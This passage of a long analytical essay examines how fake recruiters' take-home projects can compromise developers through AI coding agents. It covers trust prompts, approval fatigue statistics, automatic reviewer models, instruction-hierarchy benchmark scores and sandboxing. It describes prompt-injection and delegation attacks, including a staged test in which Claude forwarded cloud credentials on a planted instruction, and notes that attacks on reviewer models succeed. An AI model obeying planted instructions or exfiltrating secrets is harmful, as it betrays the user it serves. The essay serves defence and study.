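If authority comes from the user, it seems natural for the agent to ask the user to decide. Asking also combines what the user remembers about the recruiter with what the agent has found in the files, and it avoids paternalism by leaving the final decision to the person whose computer it is.

But the candidate has already believed a lie. If the agent asks only whether it may install some libraries, the candidate will say yes because the libraries are normal for such a project. That answer authorizes the installation but provides no evidence that it is safe. Frequent questions make this worse, and the next section covers what people agree to when they approve an action.

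Asking the user how the material arrived works better than asking only for permission, because the answer may give the agent new information that changes what it should do.

#### Let the possible harm decide

The agent could also judge an instruction by what could go wrong, rather than by who has authority. It would follow a stranger's instruction about formatting, but would hesitate to start an unknown program on a computer that stores many passwords, even if the user had asked it to. Of the four approaches, only this one deals naturally with ordinary malware, where the harmful request comes from the user.

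In a disposable environment, the agent also doesn't need to detect a lie. It can follow the whole setup guide without knowing anything about the recruiter, because there is little for a hostile program to steal.

The main objection is that nearly any program could do great harm if its author wanted it to. If an agent judges each step by its worst possible outcome, downloading the libraries and starting the program look as dangerous in an honest setup guide as in a hostile one, because libraries are programs too. An agent that stopped whenever serious harm was possible would stop at almost every project. If it stopped only at steps that looked dangerous, it would again be judging by appearances, which the attacker controls.

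A second objection is about who should decide. In a passage of the 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. An agent that refused to run the candidate's project for the candidate's own good would come close to doing this. It could avoid this by suggesting a safer place to run the project instead.

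#### The setup guide under each position

| Position | What the agent does with the setup guide | Whether it treats the recruiter's guide differently from an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow embedded instructions | Uses the guide as information and chooses the steps itself | Only if it notices that a step isn't needed |
| Follow those that serve the task | Follows all four steps | No, if the harmful step is part of the setup |
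| Ask the user | Asks before some or all of the steps | Only if it asks where the project came from |
| Let the possible harm decide | Creates the settings file, then hesitates before installing or starting anything | Only if it also considers how likely the harm is |

OpenAI's rules combine all four positions. Embedded instructions have no authority by default, the agent follows the ones that clearly serve the task if the risk is low, and it asks about the rest when the harm could be serious. This is more sensible than any one position, and it handles an honest setup guide well. With the recruiter's guide, the rules' success depends on the agent recognizing that routine steps in a stranger's project are not low risk.

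The agent has to get that from the candidate's account of how the project arrived, or from what it finds in the code. It can't get it from the guide, because the recruiter may have copied every word of the guide from an honest project.

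## What a user agrees to by trusting a project or approving an action

When the candidate opens the recruiter's folder, the coding agent asks whether they trust it. Coding agents usually don't ask where a project came from. Saying yes grants project trust, which lets the agent work normally in that folder from then on. Later, the agent may ask to run a particular command or change a particular file. Each of these approval prompts covers one action, unless the user chooses to allow all similar ones.

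Settings determine how many approval prompts the user sees. OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex, one that limits what the agent can technically do and one that sets when it must ask for approval. In some settings, a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions.

| Decision | When it happens | What the candidate has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Project trust | Once, before work begins | A short question, and whatever they have read of the project themselves |
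| Approval prompt | Before one particular action | The action, and often the agent's reason for it |
| Automatic review | Before actions that the settings send to the reviewing model | Usually nothing, unless the reviewer blocks something |

The candidate makes the broadest of these decisions at the point where they know least.

### Code that can run before the first request

Trusting a project can let code supplied by that project run immediately, before the user has typed a request. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a software monitoring company, showed this in tests of Codex and Claude Code in *Before the first prompt* (3 August 2026). No approval prompt appeared, and a user who has just trusted a folder would probably expect nothing to happen until they ask for something. The model was not involved, so even one that was excellent at spotting hostile code would not have helped.

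These were demonstrations, but Datadog mentions a take-home interview as one way a user might receive such a project. The known recruiter campaigns already exploit a similar trust prompt in a code editor.

Besides the general decision to trust a project, Codex required the user to review the exact definition of certain commands that the project can set to run automatically. A changed definition needed a new review. But the review didn't cover the contents of any program the definition referred to, and Datadog found another part of the project that needed only the general trust decision. Claude Code had no equivalent review for automatic commands, though Anthropic describes a separate prompt for some helper programs that a project supplies to connect the agent to outside services.

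Some details have since changed. On 9 November, Anthropic changed how Claude Code starts some programs, but only on Windows, and its release notes don't link the change to Datadog's finding. Crosley reports in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* that OpenAI retired one of Codex's stricter approval settings in the summer. Codex still ignores a project's own settings and automatic commands if the user has marked the project as untrusted.

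Datadog's finding differs from some earlier flaws in Claude Code, which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait until the user says yes to the trust question. In Datadog's tests the user had already said yes, so the companies consider running the code part of what the user agreed to.

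The security company Mindgard argues in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that trusting a folder in Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI means accepting every later change to it, and reports that the vendors confirmed this is intended. Codex's review of changed commands seems to be a partial exception. This lasting trust matters most to someone who has worked on a colleague's project for months. They may have trusted it when it was harmless, and they get no new prompt after an attacker alters it.

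### Whether the candidate really consents

Consent means little unless people know what they are agreeing to, can judge it, and have a real alternative.

The trust prompt often doesn't tell users what they are agreeing to. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* compares the prompts that the security company Adversa AI found in four coding agents in May 2026. All four defaulted to yes. Claude Code's prompt read, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" An earlier version had warned that the project could run code, and had also let users trust a folder while keeping its helper programs switched off, but the newer version did neither. Gemini CLI's prompt listed the helper programs by name, the one in Cursor's agent mentioned them in general terms, and the one in GitHub's Copilot CLI didn't mention them.

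A candidate who believes the recruiter would say yes to Claude Code's question without learning that this may start a program.

Even if the question mentioned the program, the candidate would have to judge whether it was harmful. Datadog Security Labs calls this a "hard (impossible) call" because a reader has to check every place where an attacker could hide something harmful.

The candidate could keep the project marked as untrusted in Codex or open it in a disposable environment, but only if they already know about these options. None of the four questions, as Help Net Security describes them, suggests a disposable environment. The obvious alternative to answering yes is to answer no, which makes it harder to finish the test and stay in the running for the job.

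Approval prompts do better because they show a specific action. Anthropic makes a good case that Claude Code's users are well placed to judge that action, since the typical user is a developer who can read commands, knows which ones delete files, and already installs software from untrusted sources several times a week.

Asking the user for approval works when the harm is visible in the request, as when the agent asks to read saved passwords. It works badly when the agent asks to start the recruiter's program, because the request is accurate and the harm is inside the program. Once running, the program doesn't need the agent's permission for anything. Anthropic warns that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can.

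Some actions, such as deleting a file, are also easier to refuse than others, such as starting the project. Even after a refusal, an agent can look for another way to get the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

### How often people approve, and whether they read

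Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

These rates don't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. For comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but they also have more reasons to reject one, such as preferring a different design.

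Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

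The study may make people look more careless than they are on their own computers. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had little to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of participants said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The artificial environment is less likely to explain the fall over the session, since it was equally artificial at the start.

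People say they are more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Even people who read carefully can misunderstand what they are approving. One interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another.

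In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading sensitive files or accessing the internet. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading code carefully and checking actions carefully seem to be separate habits. So a developer may read every line the agent adds to the recruiter's project and still pay little attention to what the agent runs.

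Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after they accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that telling developers about fake recruiters won't be enough. It doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, since the survey asked everyone only once and volunteers may differ from other developers.

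### Why people stop reading

Habituation means people respond less to something the more often they encounter it. A developer who sees an approval prompt for the first time may read it closely. If the next fifty are all harmless, reading them never changes the answer, so the developer learns to approve without reading. A later dangerous request then looks much like the others. Researchers found the same pattern with browser warnings long before coding agents existed.

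The developer's habit is partly reasonable, because checking each request takes time and almost always finds nothing wrong. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that approving requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Past approvals from such a user mostly show fatigue with prompts, so a tool that treats them as lasting preferences would be wrong about what the user wants.

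Starting a take-home project often involves ordinary steps, such as installing several components and retrying after an error. If the candidate has already approved twenty similar steps, the recruiter doesn't need to make the harmful one look especially innocent.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission prompts altogether or turned them off for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

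### The move to automatic decisions

Vendors let software make more of these decisions because frequent prompts weren't protecting people very well, and because they kept agents from working alone for long periods. Anthropic says developers at companies using its automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company's automatic reviewer keeps routine work moving and still stops higher-risk actions.

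One way to ask users for fewer approvals is to limit what the agent can reach. When Anthropic added a restricted area in which Claude Code could work freely, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. Another way is to let users write their own rules in advance. In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and their own rules stopped less overreach than either individual approvals or a reviewing model. Participants had mostly written rules that told the agent to ask them, and when it asked, they usually said yes.

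Anthropic's main answer is auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they happen. The company released it as a preview on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it generally available in July. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. By late November, it was the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Users can still choose to approve actions by hand. A project's own files can't switch auto mode on, a sensible safeguard that prevents a stranger's project from setting its own level of supervision.

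In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people saw. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, and people stopped only six that it had allowed. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to confirm everything, but wants more independent evidence. He also reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. Auto mode may well catch more of an agent's ordinary mistakes than people do, but a determined attacker can still find attacks that it misses.

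Auto mode can also misjudge what a user has agreed to. In an early test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, its reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a vague request to tidy something up as permission for a destructive step. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who does check every action.

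Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by interpreting some permissions narrowly. To clear a block in Claude Code, a user must name the action and what makes it dangerous. In Codex, overriding a block allows one more attempt at that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Project trust is far broader, since one approval covers whatever the project contains now or later.

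A deceived user is a different problem, because the automatic reviewer compares actions with what the user wants. In a controlled test inside Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email asking them to run a ready-made request in Claude Code, and the employee did. Among routine setup steps, the request included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude followed it in 24 of 25 repeated attempts. This was a staged example of the delegation pathway, using text instead of a software project. Anthropic explains that nothing looks out of place when the user gives the instruction.

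Auto mode came out after that test and might stop the same attack today, because Anthropic has since designed it never to approve sending secrets to outsiders. The recruiter's project is harder to stop, because the program can do the stealing itself once the agent starts it. Anthropic says that by default the reviewer trusts the folder the user is working in and lets the agent install the software the project lists as necessary. These defaults suit a developer's own project, but they also apply to the candidate's folder, where a stranger wrote everything.

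### Who is responsible

Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report about the question that asks users whether they trust a project. According to Help Net Security, the company's position is that a user who answers yes consents to everything in the project, and that code running afterwards is intended behaviour. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* recounts a similar answer to another security company: "this behavior is working as designed".

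There are practical reasons for this position. Building or testing almost any software means running code that came with it, and programmers set up projects to do this automatically because it saves them work. The agent therefore needs some point at which it starts treating a project as safe to run. The user also knows things the vendor doesn't, such as whether they wrote the project or got it from a stranger. Adversa AI doesn't dispute where Anthropic puts the boundary.

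Critics object that users don't know what they are agreeing to. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, they say that whether users make an informed decision is "not a close question". The SecurityWeek journalist adds that it is debatable whether uninformed consent is legal consent, but no court seems to have decided the matter.

The critics' argument applies even to careful users. Advice to open only trusted projects doesn't help a careful candidate, because they think they are already following it.

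Anthropic's own research also supports the critics. The company replaced approval prompts partly because people say yes without thinking, but it still treats one quick yes to the trust question as agreement to everything in the folder. Anthropic could fairly reply that the trust question appears only once per folder, so people have less chance to get used to it. But developers open many folders, and the vendors don't seem to have published how often anyone answers no.

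The vendors' position is a reasonable rule for deciding what counts as a software flaw, but a much weaker account of who is responsible for the harm. The candidate agreed to let an agent work on a coding test, and it is a stretch to say that they agreed to run a program that steals passwords. The recruiter is the most to blame, but the vendor can find out more easily than the candidate what will start automatically, and can change the default for everyone. Adversa AI proposes that a project's files should not be able to grant permissions on the user's behalf. Anthropic already applies this principle to switching on auto mode.

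### What a clearer question could change

A better trust prompt could warn users that saying yes may run code immediately, list what will start, and default to no. It could also offer instead to open the project with the project's own settings turned off.

Listing the programs a project can run would do little to help users judge whether to trust it. A harmful program can have an ordinary name, so a list of names may only reassure people. A job candidate who is given a coding test also expects it to run code, so a warning that it can do so might seem too obvious to matter. Longer warnings give people more to skip, and in the experiment by Li and colleagues, people missed most attacks even when an alert interrupted their work.

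Showing people exactly what an agent changed may make them more careful about what they approve. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review. These developers may have been more careful to begin with, but the result fits the idea that checking a specific change is easier than answering a general question about trust.

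The trust prompt could also include a question about how the project reached the user, and offer to open it in a disposable environment if it came from a stranger. A job candidate could accept that offer and still finish a recruiter's test, without accusing the recruiter of anything.

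## How well agents recognise hostile material

To handle the recruiter's project safely, an agent must be able to decline instructions that lack authority, such as one in a document to send someone's passwords to a stranger. It must also be able to notice that material is malicious, even if the material contains no instructions.

Two invented projects show how different these abilities are. The first is a harmless game whose documentation tells AI agents to end every reply with a particular emoji. An agent that adds the emoji has followed instructions from someone other than its user, though a search for malware would rightly find nothing. The second is a game that steals passwords when it starts and contains no text aimed at agents. An agent that starts this game at its user's request would pass a test of whether it obeys only its user, but it would still have run malware.

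A model may spot a planted instruction when asked to look for one, but follow it when working on another task. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) studies a remedy based on this difference, in which the model itself checks either the text it receives or its draft answer for conflicting instructions. This could only help if models can often detect conflicts that they would otherwise handle wrongly.

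### Declining instructions from outsiders

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well models decline instructions that conflict with higher-ranking ones. "IH" stands for instruction hierarchy, a general name for rankings like OpenAI's order of authority. It tested 32 model configurations, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, on 2,688 short scenarios. In some scenarios, a user asks for something the application's developer has forbidden. In most, the user makes an innocent request, and the conflicting instruction arrives in something the agent reads through a tool, such as an email.

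Some scenarios use simulated agents, including a coding agent, whose actions have lasting effects. The coding agent's user asks about a software project whose documentation contains an instruction from an outsider, such as to run a program the outsider chose or to send the names of local files to an outside address.

A model passes if it doesn't follow the planted instruction, whether it stops to warn the user or silently ignores the instruction. Most of the planted instructions ask for something harmless in itself, because McCauley and colleagues wanted to separate respect for authority from general caution about harm. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise malice.

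On average, models kept to the developer's rules in 84.6% of tests and to the user's request in 69.6%, but individual models varied enormously:

| Model | Developer's rules over user's request | User's request over planted text | Planted text, coding agent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google), with reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% | 56.2% |
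| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Average of all models tested | 84.6% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The coding figures come from an earlier version of the paper, which tested 37 models once each and weighted the scenarios differently, so small differences between the last two columns mean little, but large ones are still informative. Grok 4.20 followed developers' rules about as reliably as Claude Opus 4.6, yet as a coding agent it resisted only about a quarter of the planted instructions. Someone who chose it because it follows developers' rules would overestimate how well it resists instructions planted in a stranger's files.

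How well a model resists planted text also depends on how it is set up. GPT-5.4 resisted 97.2% of the time with medium reasoning and 81.2% with none. A developer can't assume that a detailed warning about untrusted text will fix a weak model. Such a warning raised Grok 4.20's resistance from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at about the same level, only reached 35.2%.

In a sample of 10,000 passes, about 96% of the answers also completed the user's task fully or nearly so, which shows that the models generally didn't resist by refusing to work.

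Models resisted 80.3% of planted requests to disclose information, but only 49.8% of planted requests to change the format of an answer. None of these instructions had any authority, so a model that judged them by authority alone would have rejected both kinds equally often. Part of the resistance seems to come from the request looking bad, and McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that safety training may have influenced some results. This matters for the candidate because routine-looking setup steps give a model few signs that anything is wrong.

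Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score also comes from short, fixed scenarios with four ways of presenting each planted instruction, so it may not hold against a real attacker, who can keep rewriting the text until something works. The models tested are no longer the newest, and later models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.0% on planted text, slightly lower than 4.6.

### What the companies report

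Anthropic has generally reported improvement in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from an outside company, Gray Swan. It also reported, based partly on a new benchmark, that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

The same part of Sonnet 5's card also covers tests in which the user is malicious. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, though it also refused more harmless ones. The September card for Mythos 5.1 likewise groups tests of malicious use and prompt injection under "agentic safety". Good results on malicious use don't cover the candidate, who is honest, though a reader could easily assume they do. An agent can become excellent at refusing to write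 malware without getting better at spotting malware that someone else wrote.

OpenAI said in March that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. This doesn't account for attacks that succeeded without anyone noticing.

### Material the agent finds and material the user supplies

In IH-Benchmark, all the planted text reaches the model through a tool. Even when the user names a software project, the agent fetches the documentation itself. OpenAI describes a similar case, in which a false email about a staff restructuring was already in the user's inbox. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails.

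An agent can learn to distrust tool output, but text that the user pastes into a request arrives as part of the user's own message. In Anthropic's internal test in February, Claude almost always followed the harmful instruction that an employee had passed on. A single scenario can't give a general failure rate, but the result contrasts sharply with the best models' near-perfect scores on text they fetched themselves.

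The candidate's folder is somewhere in between. The candidate supplies it, but the agent reads the files through its tools, so training to distrust tool output should help to some extent. This training helps least with the setup guide. McCauley and colleagues distinguish material supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. In their scenarios, users delegate no authority to the planted text, so the agent should always ignore it. But a candidate who says "get this working" has asked for more or less what the setup guide describes, so ignoring the guide would often be wrong.

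### A backdoor in a recruiter's project

In *A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer*, the software developer Roman Imankulov (2026) describes a case in which an agent noticed that a recruiter's project was malicious. In June, a woman who said she was recruiting for a small cryptocurrency start-up contacted him on LinkedIn. Over a couple of days, she explained that the company had a broken prototype and needed a lead engineer. Then she sent him a link to a public software project and asked him to look into a problem with some outdated components.

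Developers often get requests like this, but something felt wrong to him. He told The Register that he had heard of such attacks and wondered whether he was the target (*Python dev saved from disaster by intuition...and AI*).

Imankulov rented a temporary server and put the project there instead of opening it on his own computer. He then asked a coding agent to review the code and flag anything suspicious. The agent could read and search files but had no tools for changing or running anything.

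Almost immediately, the agent stopped at a file containing a backdoor, a hidden program that would run whatever the attacker's server sent it. Installing the project's components, the natural first step in the recruiter's task, would have started the backdoor. Imankulov could have let it run on the temporary server to see what it did next, but he decided he had enough evidence.

Imankulov investigated the people involved. The project's history listed a single author, a real developer with a long public record. Imankulov wrote to him, pretending to have inherited the code and to have questions about it. The developer replied that he had never worked for the company and that someone had impersonated him before. The recruiter's profile used the identity of a well-known arts journalist with no technical background. Yet when Imankulov said that the project wouldn't install, the recruiter showed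 detailed knowledge of software versions and pressed him about whether he had run the installation. He reported the project to GitHub and the recruiter to LinkedIn, but the project was still online when he published his account of the incident.

The agent found the backdoor within seconds, and Imankulov thought it did better than he would have done by reading the code himself. But he was already suspicious, and that determined what he asked it to do. If he had simply passed on the recruiter's request, the agent might well have begun by installing the components. It might have noticed the backdoor before doing so, but we can't tell from his account, because he gave it a different task and no means of installing anything.

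Imankulov admits that he could easily have run the installation himself if he had been more tired or rushed. A tired or rushed candidate would presumably also be less likely to ask an agent for a security review.

### What single successes can show

Another developer tells a similar story in the blog post *Someone tried to social engineer me via LinkedIn*. A stranger asked for help reviewing a project before a client demonstration. The developer looked the stranger up and found a plausible profile, other projects that seemed like real work, and a history of changes spread over months. The developer almost downloaded the project, but an AI agent found a backdoor in it.

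These two cases show that an agent can find a real attacker's hidden program without knowing in advance where it is, and that the approach is practical for one person with ordinary tools. This is useful for a developer deciding whether to do a review at all.

The two cases don't show how often agents catch hostile projects. An agent that caught only half of them would still catch two in a row a quarter of the time. The cases also aren't a fair sample, because people whose agent wrongly cleared a project may never find out, and those who do may be embarrassed to say so. The two backdoors also sound alike, so the developers may have received versions of the same attack. Hutchins's finding that leading models often spotted HexagonalRodent's hostile code covers more targets, but it has the same bias towards attacks that somebody noticed.

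Neither case shows how often agents raise false alarms, because an agent that called every project suspicious would have been right both times. A better test would mix hostile and harmless take-home projects, give agents ordinary requests such as "get this working", and count both the harmless projects they flagged and the hostile ones they missed.

### Why detection can be like spotting a lie

OpenAI is more pessimistic about detection. Security companies often recommend a filter between an agent and the outside world to classify incoming material as hostile or ordinary. OpenAI says these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because catching one becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context.

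The restructuring email refers to a meeting last Thursday and to a company system for checking employee records. Whether the email is honest depends on context, namely whether the meeting took place and whether the system exists, and rereading the email can't establish either. Similarly, a line in the accountant's spreadsheet saying that a supplier has a new bank account reads the same whether it's true or false.

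A malicious program has to contain its harmful code or fetch it from somewhere, and a reader can look for that, whereas a lie can be consistent with everything else on the page. Imankulov's agent didn't need to know anything about the recruiter to find the code suspicious, because honest projects have very little reason to run whatever an unknown server sends. OpenAI's argument is therefore weaker for a hidden program than for a false statement.

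Attackers can reduce this advantage by keeping the harmful part out of the project, as in Mozilla 0DIN's demonstration. Many legitimate projects download other software during setup, and whether such a download is dangerous may depend on who controls the place it comes from. The agent then again needs facts about people that aren't in the files.

The user can supply some of those facts, such as how the recruiter got in touch. These facts would give the agent a better reason to be wary of a step it couldn't explain, though they wouldn't prove that the project was hostile.

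OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or affordable. Greater intelligence should help a model work out which facts are missing but can't supply them, so even a very capable agent would sometimes have to answer that it doesn't know.

OpenAI has written that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The comparison seems right, because people have become better at recognising particular frauds, but fraudsters have changed their stories. OpenAI concludes that designers should try to stop the deception and also limit what a deceived agent can do.

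### What a clean result is worth

Inspection can still be worthwhile without being reliable enough to depend on. A calculation with invented figures shows how much it might help. Suppose that 5% of the projects strangers send to developers are hostile, and that an agent's inspection catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. For 2,000 projects, the results would be:

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
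|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the agent | 10 | 1,805 | 1,815 |
| Flagged by the agent | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Ten of the 1,815 cleared projects are hostile. The risk was one in 20 before the inspection, which takes a few minutes, and is about one in 180 for a project that has been cleared.

It may not be enough for someone who keeps valuable passwords on the same computer. A candidate who ran 20 cleared projects during a long job search would have about a 10% chance of running at least one hostile program. A company whose developers opened hundreds of cleared projects should expect to run some hostile programs.

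Slightly more than half of the flagged projects are harmless. The agent flags only a small share of harmless projects, but they far outnumber the hostile ones. A candidate who dropped every flagged application would turn away 95 honest employers to avoid 90 attackers.

A warning is easier to check than a clean result. The agent can point to the suspicious code and explain what it does, as Imankulov's agent did, and the user or another developer can then look at that code. When an agent finds nothing, the user has no specific code to check, so it would help if the agent reported what it had read and what it couldn't check, instead of calling the project safe.

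The 0.55% figure depends heavily on who is asking. Someone like Imankulov, who already suspects the recruiter, is probably looking at a project from a group in which hostile projects are much more common. If half the projects in that group were hostile, about 9.5% of the cleared ones would still be hostile. A user who had good reason for suspicion before the inspection should therefore remain fairly suspicious after a clean result.

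The figure also depends on attackers keeping the same methods. If they learned to hide their code well enough that inspection caught only half of the hostile projects, the hostile share of cleared projects would rise from 0.55% to 2.7%. Users would get the same reassuring message and might not notice that it had become less reliable.

### Why two checks may fail together

A second agent could inspect every project that the first one clears. If it also caught 90% of hostile projects, and its mistakes were independent of the first agent's, it would miss only one of the ten hostile projects that the first agent missed. The hostile share of cleared projects would fall to about 0.06%.

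That result holds only if the agents' mistakes are unrelated. If the second agent missed the same ten projects and wrongly flagged the same harmless ones, the share would still be 0.55%, and the second inspection would have given the user only unjustified confidence.

Similar models are likely to make the same mistakes. Their developers probably trained them on much of the same public code, so they may have learned similar patterns for what a normal project looks like. They also read the same files and lack the same facts about the recruiter. If whether a download is hostile depends on who controls it, a second reading of the project won't reveal that either.

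Attackers can increase the overlap by testing their projects on AI models in advance, as HexagonalRodent apparently did. If they send out only the projects that pass, a candidate who uses a similar model is repeating a test that the project has already passed. The 90% success rate from the first inspection would be a poor guide to the second. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* adds that asking an agent to review hostile code can itself cause harm, based on a demonstration that worked with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

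Models don't always share their weaknesses. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, the way of presenting a planted instruction that misled models most often on average misled Grok 4.20 least often. The tests measured whether models declined instructions, not whether they found malware, but the result suggests that a second opinion from an unrelated model is worth more than asking the same model twice. An attacker can also test against several models, though each additional model makes the work harder.

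A second check helps most when it relies on different evidence from the first. Imankulov, for example, messaged the project's supposed author, who knew whether he had written the code. His answer would not have depended on how well the attacker had hidden the backdoor.

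## Limiting the damage when an agent is deceived

A fake recruiter may get past every check described so far. The candidate believes the story, the agent finds nothing wrong with the code, and the program runs. The damage then depends on what the program can access.

Anthropic says the risk of using an agent depends on how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Better models have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. After an internal test in which an employee passed a malicious request to Claude, Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented the theft. Blocking the outgoing message or keeping the cloud credentials where Claude couldn't open them would have worked whatever the employee or Claude intended. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would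 also have carried them out.

Protection should hold even if both the user and the agent are fooled. It should also be hard to remove on the spot, because a candidate who trusts the recruiter will probably switch off anything that gets in the way of the test.

### The customer service comparison

In March 2026, OpenAI compared an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but deals with strangers, who may lie about a refund never arriving or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects that someone will eventually mislead the worker, so its software limits how much any customer can get back and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human worker would have in the agent's position, and building the same controls for the agent.

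The comparison is useful because a refund cap works without anyone judging whether the customer is honest. But the employer set that cap in advance and hasn't been fooled, and the worker can't raise it. In the candidate's case, the recruiter has fooled the same person who controls the agent's settings. If the candidate can raise a cap with one click, it offers much weaker protection.

Refunds are also easy to limit because a company can cap the amount, for example at $50. A thief who gets a password usually gets all the access it provides. For passwords and keys, the company can instead limit what each one opens and for how long, or keep it away from the agent.

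### Sources and sinks

OpenAI combines this comparison with source and sink analysis, an older method from software security. An attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (an ability that does harm if misused), so removing either one stops the attack. For an agent, the source is often outside content, and the sink may be sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

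| Case | Source | Sink | What the user could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate's project | The recruiter's folder | Running programs on a computer that holds passwords | The passwords |
| The client's spreadsheet | Descriptions that suppliers wrote | Sending emails | The agent's ability to send without review |
| The colleague's file | A change that an attacker made | Access to the employer's systems | Any access the task doesn't need |

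In all three cases the user wants the agent to work with the material, so removing the source would mean giving up the task. This makes the sink the better place to intervene.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI companies, describes a similar idea that Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent becomes much more dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta has proposed never giving an agent all three at once. The candidate's agent has to read the project, so it should lose access to either the private data or the outside world. This rule addresses theft, but a program with no outside connection can still delete the candidate's files.

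### The main measures

#### Disposable environments

Microsoft advises doing take-home projects in a disposable environment and warns against using a work computer that has access to live systems or the company's code. A disposable environment holds little worth stealing, so it limits the damage from ordinary malware as well as from text that misleads the agent.

The candidate can lose the protection by signing in to a personal account inside the environment, or by copying the finished project to their own computer. Microsoft reports that one of the campaign's main malware families can check whether it's in a virtual machine. An uneventful run in one is therefore weak evidence that the project is safe to copy.

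An isolated environment takes time to set up, and the agent can do less in it. Anthropic's chat product runs code in temporary containers on Anthropic's servers, where the code can do little harm but also can't reach the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen. Corporate security teams then asked why their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring. Isolation software can also have flaws.

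#### Withholding passwords and keys

Keeping passwords out of an agent's working environment prevents attackers from stealing them there. Anthropic makes this point about Claude Cowork, which keeps the user's credentials outside the agent's virtual machine and gives the machine a limited token for each session. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's own access.

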